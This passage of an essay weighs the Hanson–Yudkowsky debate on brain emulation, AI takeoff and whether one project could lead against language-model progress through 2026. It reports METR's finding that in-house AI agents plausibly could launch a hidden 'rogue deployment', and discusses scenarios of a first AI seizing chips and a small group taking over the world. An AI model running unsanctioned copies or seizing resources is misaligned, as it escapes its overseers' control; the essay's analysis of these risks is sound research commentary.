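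djbinder estimates that each of the first emulations would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class GPUs, cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour, and run at most about five times faster than a person. All the processors have to exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond per step, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. The thousandfold speeds in Shulman's scenarios would therefore require very different hardware. These estimates are rough, and djbinder notes that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices that support them.

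The hourly price is also based on present-day computing costs. If emulation arrives in 2048 and computing follows the slower of the roadmap's two trends until then, the price would fall from $40,000 an hour to about $15. Emulations would then be cheap enough to compete with human workers from the start, and their owners could run many copies at once, which is the hardware overhang that Sandberg described.

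Cheaper computing would help designed AI just as much. djbinder estimates that the 20,000 GPUs needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Emulations would have to offer something that AI could not, such as a particular person's judgement or values.

Some people hope emulations would be safer. Yudkowsky, who in 2008 wanted programmers to design a mind they fully understood, now sees more hope in enhancing human intelligence. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a panel discussion, he imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of the group, observe the effects and proceed carefully towards greater intelligence. He argued that many humans start out friendly, and that people can tell whether they have made a human smarter. He thought a young AI's good answers reveal little about whether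 it will remain friendly when it is much more capable. On the same panel, Sandberg described emulation as a slow and expensive alternative that would at least begin with human motives.

djbinder doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Small chemical changes can alter a person's character, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. Developers can also inspect and test an AI in ways that may be harder with a copied brain. To learn about human values, they could interview living people or study language models, which have already absorbed a great deal of human writing.

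In Yudkowsky's proposal, the other uploads would watch for such changes. This would work only if they noticed a harmful change before the altered upload could outwit them. They would also need time, which they would not have if companies continued to build more capable AI. Yudkowsky supports an international ban on building such systems, and djbinder agrees that emulation has its best chance of mattering under a global moratorium. In the memo, djbinder estimates a chance of about 1 percent that such a moratorium holds and emulations are useful. The estimate is the product of two guesses of 10 percent, so it mainly reflects djbinder's pessimism about both conditions.

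Research on emulation might also make the danger worse before it offers any protection. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that partial progress would mainly help AI developers, as in Bostrom's argument about neuromorphic AI. djbinder considers the effect tiny, estimating that investing $100 million in emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day and emulation itself by only about nine days.

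## How language models compare with what each side expected

Language models now come closer than any other machines to doing human mental work. By late 2026 they had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their abilities are still uneven. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin listed both a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI and AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

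Language models are not copies of brains, so Yudkowsky was right that AI would pull ahead of brain emulation. But their developers used a method he had advised against, and the models resemble emulated brains in several ways.

### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with a neural network of fairly simple design. Most use the transformer, which consists of many similar layers, each combining information from different parts of the preceding text. A programmer can write a basic version in a few hundred lines of code. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values.

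The developers then train the network on a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. They divide the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

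In gradient descent, a computer calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can predict many kinds of text well, including passages not in its training data.

At this stage the model can continue a document but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. They also give it tasks in subjects like mathematics and programming, check the results automatically, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A model trained this way can learn methods that no person demonstrated.

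Programmers write the learning procedure, and training produces the mechanisms the finished model uses to translate a sentence or find a bug. Researchers can discover some of those mechanisms afterwards, but the model works whether or not they do.

### Between an em and a hand-coded mind

The table compares a language model with the two machines that Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed. The GPU figures for running an em or a language model come from djbinder's estimates.

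| | Hand-coded AI, as Yudkowsky imagined it | Em | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its design | Principles that programmers understand | One person's brain | A simple network, adjusted by training |
| Source of its knowledge | Teachers and electronic data | That person's memories | Writing by millions of people, then practice on tasks |
| Do its makers know how it thinks? | Yes | Not necessarily | Only in part |
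| Hardware | Perhaps one desktop computer from 2008 | 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs | Tens of thousands of GPUs to train, 8 to 16 to run one copy |
| Can its owner copy it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ems and language models both get their abilities from human minds without anyone first working out a theory of thought. Yudkowsky had warned against building AI that way. Language models also fit Shulman's picture of a skilled worker that an owner can copy as many times as the available computers allow.

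Ems and language models differ mainly in what their developers reproduce. An em's makers would copy the parts of the brain that cause a person's behaviour. A language model's makers have only the behaviour, mostly as writing, and use gradient descent to find some way of predicting it. A person might write that the soup is too hot because she burned her tongue, but a language model can produce the same sentence without a tongue or anything that works like one. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a language model is closer to a simulation of human writing than to an emulation of a writer.

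A language model also doesn't correspond to any one person. An em of an engineer would have her memories, temperament and skills, including skills she had never written down. A language model is trained on text about far more subjects than any engineer could study, but it can learn unwritten skills only from the traces they leave in its training data or from practice.

### Whether language models imitate people

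In April 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models.) He was disputing some people's claim that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it.

One of his examples was a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The person making the list only has to multiply, for example 7,907 by 7,919 to get 62,615,533. But a model that receives the product first must factor it to predict what comes next, and for large enough primes no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

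Even ordinary text can be harder to predict than to write. Scientists report the results of an experiment after they have done it, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per word. Yudkowsky wrote that an outside mind would have to know a particular person very well to predict which mistakes that person would make. It could then play the person convincingly, mistakes included, without being equally prone to error.

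Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a model trained on it thought like a human. Most of his critics accepted that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but several objected that this reveals little about how a model thinks. One reader called the essay a motte-and-bailey, meaning that its title makes a bold claim about what GPTs are, while its argument defends only a modest claim about what their training rewards.

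A detailed reply to the essay pointed out that models and people both have limited resources. People would also benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but nobody can learn much about human thought from that. Random human errors may be about as hard to predict as lottery numbers. For systematic errors, the method that uses the fewest resources may be to reproduce the process that causes them, which would make the model more like a person.

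Another critic imagined a version of rock, paper, scissors in which each player receives the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with an unbreakable code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program that wins only a third of its games is doing no better than chance and has learned nothing about codes.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, agreed that GPTs were best thought of as predictors. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, as it works out what a person would write, or in the text it produces by predicting a person's reasoning. For example, someone who wants to know how a news story will end can ask the model for the ending, or ask it to write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the ending. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability must come from following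 steps it learned from people. Christiano thought each method had advantages, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected this to remain an empirical question until well after AI had transformed the world.

Training on tasks has since made the original argument less important. A LessWrong reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that by 2024 the limits of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question, because developers were using so many other methods. Models have now proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, so they are not limited to human ability, at least in mathematics. But they could have found those proofs by combining humanlike steps faster and more persistently than people do, or by thinking quite differently.

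In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that prediction describes language models at only one level. People are also predictors at that level, he writes, because their brains predict what they will sense next. On this view, knowing that a system learned by prediction leaves most questions about how it thinks unanswered.

The dispute matters in practice to social scientists who use language models in place of human subjects. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) proposes treating language models as implicit computational models of humans. Economists already work out what an idealised rational person, *Homo economicus*, would do in a given situation. They could also give a language model, "*Homo silicus*", money, information and preferences and observe its choices.

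Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, is more cautious. She regards the models as powerful pattern matchers and would use them for something close to prediction, within limits that researchers state in advance. An accurate em would need fewer such limits because it would reproduce the processes behind a person's choices. Researchers have good reason to trust a language model's answers only where they have compared them with real people's.

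### Which route came first

In 2023 a retrospective on the debate compared Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions with about fifteen years of events. To avoid picking especially good or bad examples, its author took predictions only from the published collection, which includes the 2011 debate and some later summaries. For each prediction, he asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

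He judged that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before ems, but gave him only a little credit because both men had been very unsure about dates. Yudkowsky had summarised his position as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". The evidence for AI coming first has become much stronger since 2023, as language models have advanced quickly and nobody has finished emulating a fly.

Who was right still depends on how the prediction is read. In his November 2008 summary, Hanson compared emulation with hand-coding. Programmers did not write the algorithms that a language model uses to think, so on a strict reading neither route has produced the leading machines. On a broader reading, the question was whether anyone would have to copy a brain, and Yudkowsky's answer that no one would have to looks correct. The broader reading is fairer, since Hanson argued for emulation mostly by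 arguing against building intelligence any other way. But Yudkowsky expected designed AI to win because people would come to understand intelligence, and that has not happened.

The retrospective favored Yudkowsky most clearly on Cyc, the hand-typed collection of common-sense facts. Cyc's owners said it had grown to 25 million statements using 40,000 kinds of relation. It still had customers, who could check each step of its reasoning. But language models were far more capable than Cyc, and their developers had not needed its collection, which Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import.

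Yudkowsky's explanation of Cyc's failure has held up less well. He thought the program contained no knowledge of Paris because its words had meaning only for human readers. A language model also begins with arbitrary symbols, and it could learn much the same relationships if developers replaced each word in its training text with its own random string. Language models became capable while learning mostly from text, without senses or a body. Lenat seems to have been right that a machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but he tried to enter it by hand in a form that people had designed.

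### Computing power

The retrospective favored Hanson's view on computing power. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter more than larger or faster computers, and had guessed that a 2008 desktop might run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architectures deserved little credit for recent successes.

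His description fits the beginning of modern AI well. AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs, started a boom in neural networks in 2012. Neural networks were decades old, but AlexNet's creators used GPUs, which let them train a much larger one in about a week. According to the retrospective, the computing used to train AI systems doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, which works out to about 65,000-fold growth.

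Some readers thought this judgment too harsh on Yudkowsky. One compared sending modern GPUs back to 2008 with sending back the papers that explain how to build a transformer. He thought researchers with the papers would have got quite far on the computers they already had, whereas people had little use for so much computing power until somebody invented suitable algorithms. Another reader thought algorithms contributed at most about half, even on the estimates most favourable to Yudkowsky.

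A third reader noted that training a model takes far more computing than running it. By 2023 a laptop could run a small language model, which seemed to slightly support Yudkowsky's guess about desktops. Others replied that small models were much worse than the best ones, and that a mind should be able to keep learning, which a laptop could not support. Leading models still need far more computing power than Yudkowsky guessed. The 8 to 16 GPUs that djbinder assigns to each copy have roughly a hundred thousand times the power of a 2008 desktop.

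In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that recent results had come from spending huge amounts on computing. He attributed this to the researchers' limited understanding and denied that computer science required such spending. He could be right, since nobody knows how little hardware an ideally designed mind would need. But he had also forecast how people would actually build AI, and Hanson's emphasis on hardware was much more accurate on that question. Yudkowsky did allow in 2008–2013 that a large agency might develop AI on enormous computers from the start, though he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms".

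### A few insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky expected AI to need about ten major insights, and Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. The retrospective favoured Hanson on the kind of work AI developers do, citing an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small changes instead of a few large ones.

One commenter disputed this example. He wrote that the transformer's central idea was very simple and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in the amount of computing used. He expected that the first system to reach any given level of ability would contain many awkward fixes, which developers would remove later as they understood it better. He was willing to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code.

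The retrospective's author tried to state the disagreement more exactly and found that it contained several questions. Hanson looked better on whether improvements would come from many people in different places and at different times, and Yudkowsky on whether the finished design would be elegant. The question of whether progress would be incremental was probably too ambiguous to score. It was unclear who was right about whether researchers can recognise an important idea before they see it work.

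The main ideas behind language models could fit within Yudkowsky's limit of ten insights. They include gradient descent, the transformer, learning from text, and practice on tasks that a computer can check. They do not include Bayesian networks, his example of what an insight should look like. His ideal insight would also have explained why a mind works, but the transformer came with no such explanation. Developers learned how capable it could become mainly by training larger versions.

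### One system with many skills

In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky claimed another success. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", which suggested that one general system could handle many subjects. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson thought each subject would need its own training and so did not expect anything like GPT-3. Yudkowsky added that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued.

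The retrospective's author searched the collection for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find that argument. He did find Yudkowsky saying that a machine able to replace a human in a job such as biology research could also learn many other jobs. That claim implies that a capable AI will have broad abilities, but not that its design will be simple.

The breadth of language models counts against Hanson's view that intelligence is a collection of specialised tools. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he argued that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. A language model may well contain thousands of specialised mechanisms, which would fit this description. But Hanson expected people to build the tools one by one, whereas gradient descent builds them together from data, without anyone having to identify them first.

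### The need for human knowledge

Yudkowsky's best evidence that machines can do without human knowledge came in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level entirely by playing against itself. He wrote that it had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much human knowledge.

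Language models seemed to support Hanson's view. Their developers train them on much of what people have written and put great effort into choosing the mixture of text. According to the retrospective, Google's paper on its model PaLM 2 credited 18 people with work on the data, more than on the architecture. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and far more varied situations than Go, had also started by learning from human players.

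The retrospective nevertheless called the predictions too vague for either man to claim a clear win. Christiano commented that he would have given this point to Hanson, because the most useful AI systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not produce new knowledge.

The second half of Christiano's observation is out of date, because models have now produced important new mathematics. They first learned from human mathematics and then improved through practice. That supports Hanson's view that a capable machine must start with a large stock of human knowledge. It also supports Yudkowsky's view that a good enough learning method can go well beyond that stock. Yudkowsky never proposed that a mind should learn without data.

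This evidence also weakens Hanson's argument that computers would most likely get the contents of human minds through emulation. Developers have since found a much cheaper way, which is to train models on writing that people had already put online. That writing omits what people know but never write down, but it has been enough for machines to do a great deal of skilled work.

### Adding up the score

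Overall, the retrospective slightly favored Hanson, or called it a draw if Cyc is weighted heavily. That tally also includes two verdicts on how easily AI developers can share their work. Christiano thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions, since Hanson believed the decisive period was still far off and Yudkowsky expected much to change when it arrived.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, had a similar argument with readers in 2022, after he wrote that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk unusual weight. He cited Yudkowsky's early design for a general intelligence, saying that nobody seemed to have built anything significant on it. One critic answered that Yudkowsky had never said neural networks could not work, only that he favoured other methods. The critic was amazed that anyone could think ten years of deep learning, the training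 of many-layered neural networks, strongly vindicated Hanson.

Garfinkel thought Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and had overestimated how many separate modules an AI would need. But he thought Hanson's emphasis on computing and data was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's idea that a small team could find some deep insights and, with the computers of the time, build a system that took over the world.

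Garfinkel and his critic were partly scoring different claims. Yudkowsky's record looks better on whether a general learning machine was possible without copying a brain, while Hanson's looks better on what resources its builders would need. Neither gave probabilities for most of these questions in 2008, so there is no neutral way to combine the answers. One reader of the retrospective remarked that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after the date has passed.

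### What Yudkowsky and Hanson have said since

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that events had fit his views better than Hanson's. He thought AlphaGo and its successors were surprising under Hanson's approach, and that people could always find a smooth trend afterwards that made such events look expected. Another participant in the discussion objected that nobody could verify this without probabilities stated in advance.

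The same year, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued" to Hanson. He offered this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than the views he was prepared to defend, but it is also an admission that his 2008 picture was wrong about which methods would work soon. He credited others with foreseeing this, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that enlarging neural networks would be enough to produce GPT-2 and GPT-3.

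Hanson has continued to take emulation seriously. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected economic growth to speed up enormously sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He wrote that this AI might come in the form of brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms". In February 2024 he compared ems with language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast's summary puts full human-level AI 60 to 90 years away, or roughly 2084 to 2114, and mentions a pause in innovation lasting several centuries.

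About ten years after publishing *The Age of Em*, Hanson discussed the book again in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He said ems were much easier to predict than other kinds of AI because people know so much about human brains and behaviour, while language models could still develop in a vast number of directions. Their predictability is a good reason to write a detailed book about ems, but it doesn't make them more likely to arrive first. Hanson granted that ems were "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but he still saw "a substantial chance" that they would be the first to reach human level.

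In the same interview, Hanson said he had come to fear that the age of em would arrive later than he had hoped, though not because of the success of language models. He expects falling birth rates and other harmful cultural trends to shrink the world's population and slow innovation, perhaps until a different civilisation takes over. Such a decline would delay AI as well as emulation, so it gives little reason to expect emulation first. For emulation to come first, language models and their successors would have to stay below human level for decades while brain research continued.

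## Whether language models favour one leading project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky cared about the route to machine intelligence partly because it seemed to affect whether one project could get far ahead of the others. In 2008 AI projects used many different designs, and Yudkowsky expected that an improvement to one system would do little for the others. He also thought a good design would need little hardware, so a small team might pull ahead before anyone noticed. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as designs do in most industries, and he expected developers to share standards and trade what they made.

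Since then, several companies have built similar language models, and all have advanced quickly. Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on the number of competitors. Progress has been much faster than Hanson expected, but it has taken years, whereas the foom Yudkowsky described would take weeks or hours.

How fast AI takes off and whether one project or many would lead it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander associates a slow takeoff with competition among many governments and firms, and a fast one with a single actor in complete control. But a whole industry can also speed up together, as in Hanson's 2008 example.

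### Several companies at the front

In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two events suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI were close in capability. On 23 November both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 5 December their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

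Coincidences like these are easier to notice than discoveries that one company makes alone, so they do not prove that the two companies are equal. A company might also hold back a finished proof until a rival publishes. Even so, OpenAI could hardly have released its proof on the same day as Anthropic without comparable abilities.

The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model or train it further. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted such models. So people outside the leading companies can get abilities close to those of the best public models after a fairly short wait, whether or not those companies share their models.

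The cost of hardware limits how many companies can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the computers in Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, could draw 946 megawatts. A secret team in a basement could not build or hide such a facility. Christiano, in a passage that readers later discussed under the essay *Foom & Doom 1*, similarly thought that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008, because AI projects had become so expensive. People were now mostly asking whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. If one company did and its rivals did not, that would still be a local takeoff, but it would begin with a giant company.

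### Sharing designs and sharing knowledge

The 2023 retrospective on the debate judged that Hanson was clearly right that AI developers could share their work. By then most leading systems used the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with text, speech and images. Developers also reused what networks had already learned. For example, they adapted language models to handle images, and merged two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

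Several readers disagreed about whether AIs would share learned knowledge. In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted that even two AIs with the same design would form their concepts separately, and that their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Christiano thought Yudkowsky had won this point, because developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch. He was surprised by how much they threw away.

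Averaging weights also works on language models, but the models generally need to share a starting point and early training. Two companies usually start their models from different random values, so the same position in each network can end up with a different function. One reader said that if each of two models has learned a fact the other hasn't, there is no easy way to combine them into one model that knows both. Another reader thought developers had little reason to try, since most language models learn from much the same text.

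A rival can catch up with the leader without merging their models. It can use the same published design and train its own model on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. By 2023 hobbyists were using GPT-4's answers to improve smaller models. Distillation has become a political issue, and The Business Times reported on a crackdown (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

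Distillation has limits. The rival still has to pay for training, and it can learn only what the answers reveal. It also needs access to the leader's model, which it lacks if the leader keeps the model in-house. But anyone who obtains a copy of the weights immediately gets everything the model has learned.

Hanson was right that designs would converge, though Yudkowsky was right that separately trained systems would have trouble exchanging what they had learned. Convergence matters more to whether one project pulls ahead, because Yudkowsky had expected incompatible designs to keep each project's improvements from spreading to the others.

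### How much a lead is worth

Public models do not show how far ahead a company is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have.

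Companies also keep their methods secret. In late 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic knows useful things its rivals don't, and that the rivals could use them, which would be much harder if every project had its own incompatible design.

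Secrecy can preserve a project's lead, and a lead of the same number of months is a larger advantage when progress is faster. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much longer the leader's tasks would be than a follower's if both improved at the same rate.

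| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

At the current rate, a company six months ahead would have models that could complete tasks about three times as long as its rival's models could. That is a large commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how it would let the company overpower everyone else. If the doubling time fell to one month, a six-month lead might be enough to do so. Faster progress can therefore make an ordinary lead decisive, but only if rivals remain months behind and cannot copy the leader's work sooner.

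These ratios apply to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Limits on chips could widen the gap between countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access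 to such data centres entirely. Such limits hold back Chinese developers as a group but leave the American companies competing with one another. They would produce a single leader only if the US government combined those companies' work, as in Shulman's scenario of a national project.

### Copies of a model as AI researchers

AI companies have begun to use language models in a loop like Shulman's, in which copied engineers improve the technology that produces them. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

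Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person only supervised. Over 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but Claude did none of it entirely on its own.

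The increase since February is striking, even though the ratings may be imprecise because the company's own model made them. But the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress, since a person's decision about which experiment to run could matter more than a hundred pieces of code that Claude writes to carry it out.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions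 to the most important parts of model training without human help.

#### Whether the loop will keep accelerating

A twofold speed-up shows that the feedback loop exists, but the loop may still weaken over time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three steps: better models supply more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. Progress will speed up without additional hardware only if the three steps together are strong enough. The same condition decides whether Shulman's ems produce an explosion or a slowdown.

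Davidson was most impressed by the first step, because a moderate improvement in the models had led to a large increase in useful labour. He was less sure about the second step. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so extra labour may eventually achieve little without extra hardware. The recent speed-up is evidence that extra labour can bring large gains even when hardware is limited, but the limit could become serious later. Davidson also noted that some new methods may work only in larger training runs, which would slow a company without more hardware. He concluded that the process "still could go either way".

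Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts more weight on hardware. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on research labour, L, and the computing power available for research, C:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If computing power for experiments (C) stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much labour makes it about 45 times as fast. To get a thousandfold speed-up, a company would also need a thousand times as much computing power. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. After he allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

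Even under this formula, copying researchers could speed up progress enormously. But the copies run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments, so it cannot increase both without limit. Hanson's point about opportunity cost also applies, because customers already pay to use language models, and a company that keeps more of its chips for research has fewer left to serve them.

#### How language models differ from ems

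Each of Shulman's ems would start with a good engineer's skill and judgement. Language models are still much better at some parts of research than at others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes a test, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Until models improve at such choices, a company with a million copies will still depend on a few people to direct them.

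A company also cannot count on the loyalty that Shulman expected from carefully chosen ems. In its progress report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Companies therefore need to put some effort into supervising their artificial researchers, which might not keep the company's secrets.

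Language models, unlike emulations, became useful gradually, and this difference matters most for whether one project leads or many do. An emulation is useless until it works, so the first team to succeed could go from no artificial engineers to millions while its rivals still had none. Language models helped with small pieces of code long before they could lead research, and several companies had such models at each stage. Alexander quotes Christiano's version of this argument, that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it.

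The loop could still favour one company if it runs faster there than elsewhere. On an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. If, for illustration, Anthropic continued at 1.9 and its rivals at 1.4, its lead would grow each year by half a year of progress at the old rate, which its rivals would need about four months to match. But METR said that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is increasing its lead.

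### A later design that a small group could build

All of this evidence concerns language models, and some researchers expect a different kind of AI to replace them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, the ability to work things out much better and faster than humans in almost every field. He expects somebody to discover how the human brain learns and to build neuromorphic AI, a program that learns the same way.

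Byrnes thinks the method must be fairly simple. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes it starts life with almost no knowledge. Like Yudkowsky, he points to the genome's small size. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same basic brain design. Scientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that does what the cortex does.

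He guesses that one gaming GPU could train such an AI to human level in perhaps a couple of weeks. Once a brain-like program began to do impressive things, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 more person-years of research. That could happen within two years, or even a week. He notes that *AI 2027*, a scenario about language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

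Byrnes expects such a sudden jump because brain-like AI would not get its abilities by imitating people, which is what made language models useful early. It would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the research would therefore go into making it useful at all, and little more would be needed to take it beyond human ability. This scenario resembles Yudkowsky's foom, but it doesn't require the AI to improve itself. Byrnes thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, the jump will already have happened.

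Low hardware needs would help a small group get ahead, but they would also help everyone else catch up. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method became known. If training takes two weeks, a rival that learns the method could have its own system two weeks later. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of such AIs, so a large company could then run far more copies than the discoverers. The discoverers would keep their lead only if they kept the method secret or used their head start very effectively. Byrnes thinks they might use it that effectively, since the first AI to seize some chips would become better at seizing more.

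In the longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter accepts that a new design might replace language models but expects a slower takeoff, lasting from six months to a few years. The commenter argues that researchers would probably build an inefficient version first and run it on a huge cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody would have a system that could automate large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, so that its benefits arrived gradually. The basic method behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers took many years to get from the early versions to the current ones.

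Another reader pointed out that evolution proceeds by small steps, so most parts of the brain's method must have been useful before the whole was complete. Somebody replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes doubted that imitation would help a brain-like AI. He wrote that a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and would learn less if she automatically repeated it. He compared language models to the older Go programs that AlphaGo overtook. His critic replied that those programs had come fairly close to the best human players. On that comparison, language models would automate much human work before the new design arrived. The new design would then need vast computing power and a year or two to overtake the best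 humans, which is very different from a small group surprising an unprepared world.

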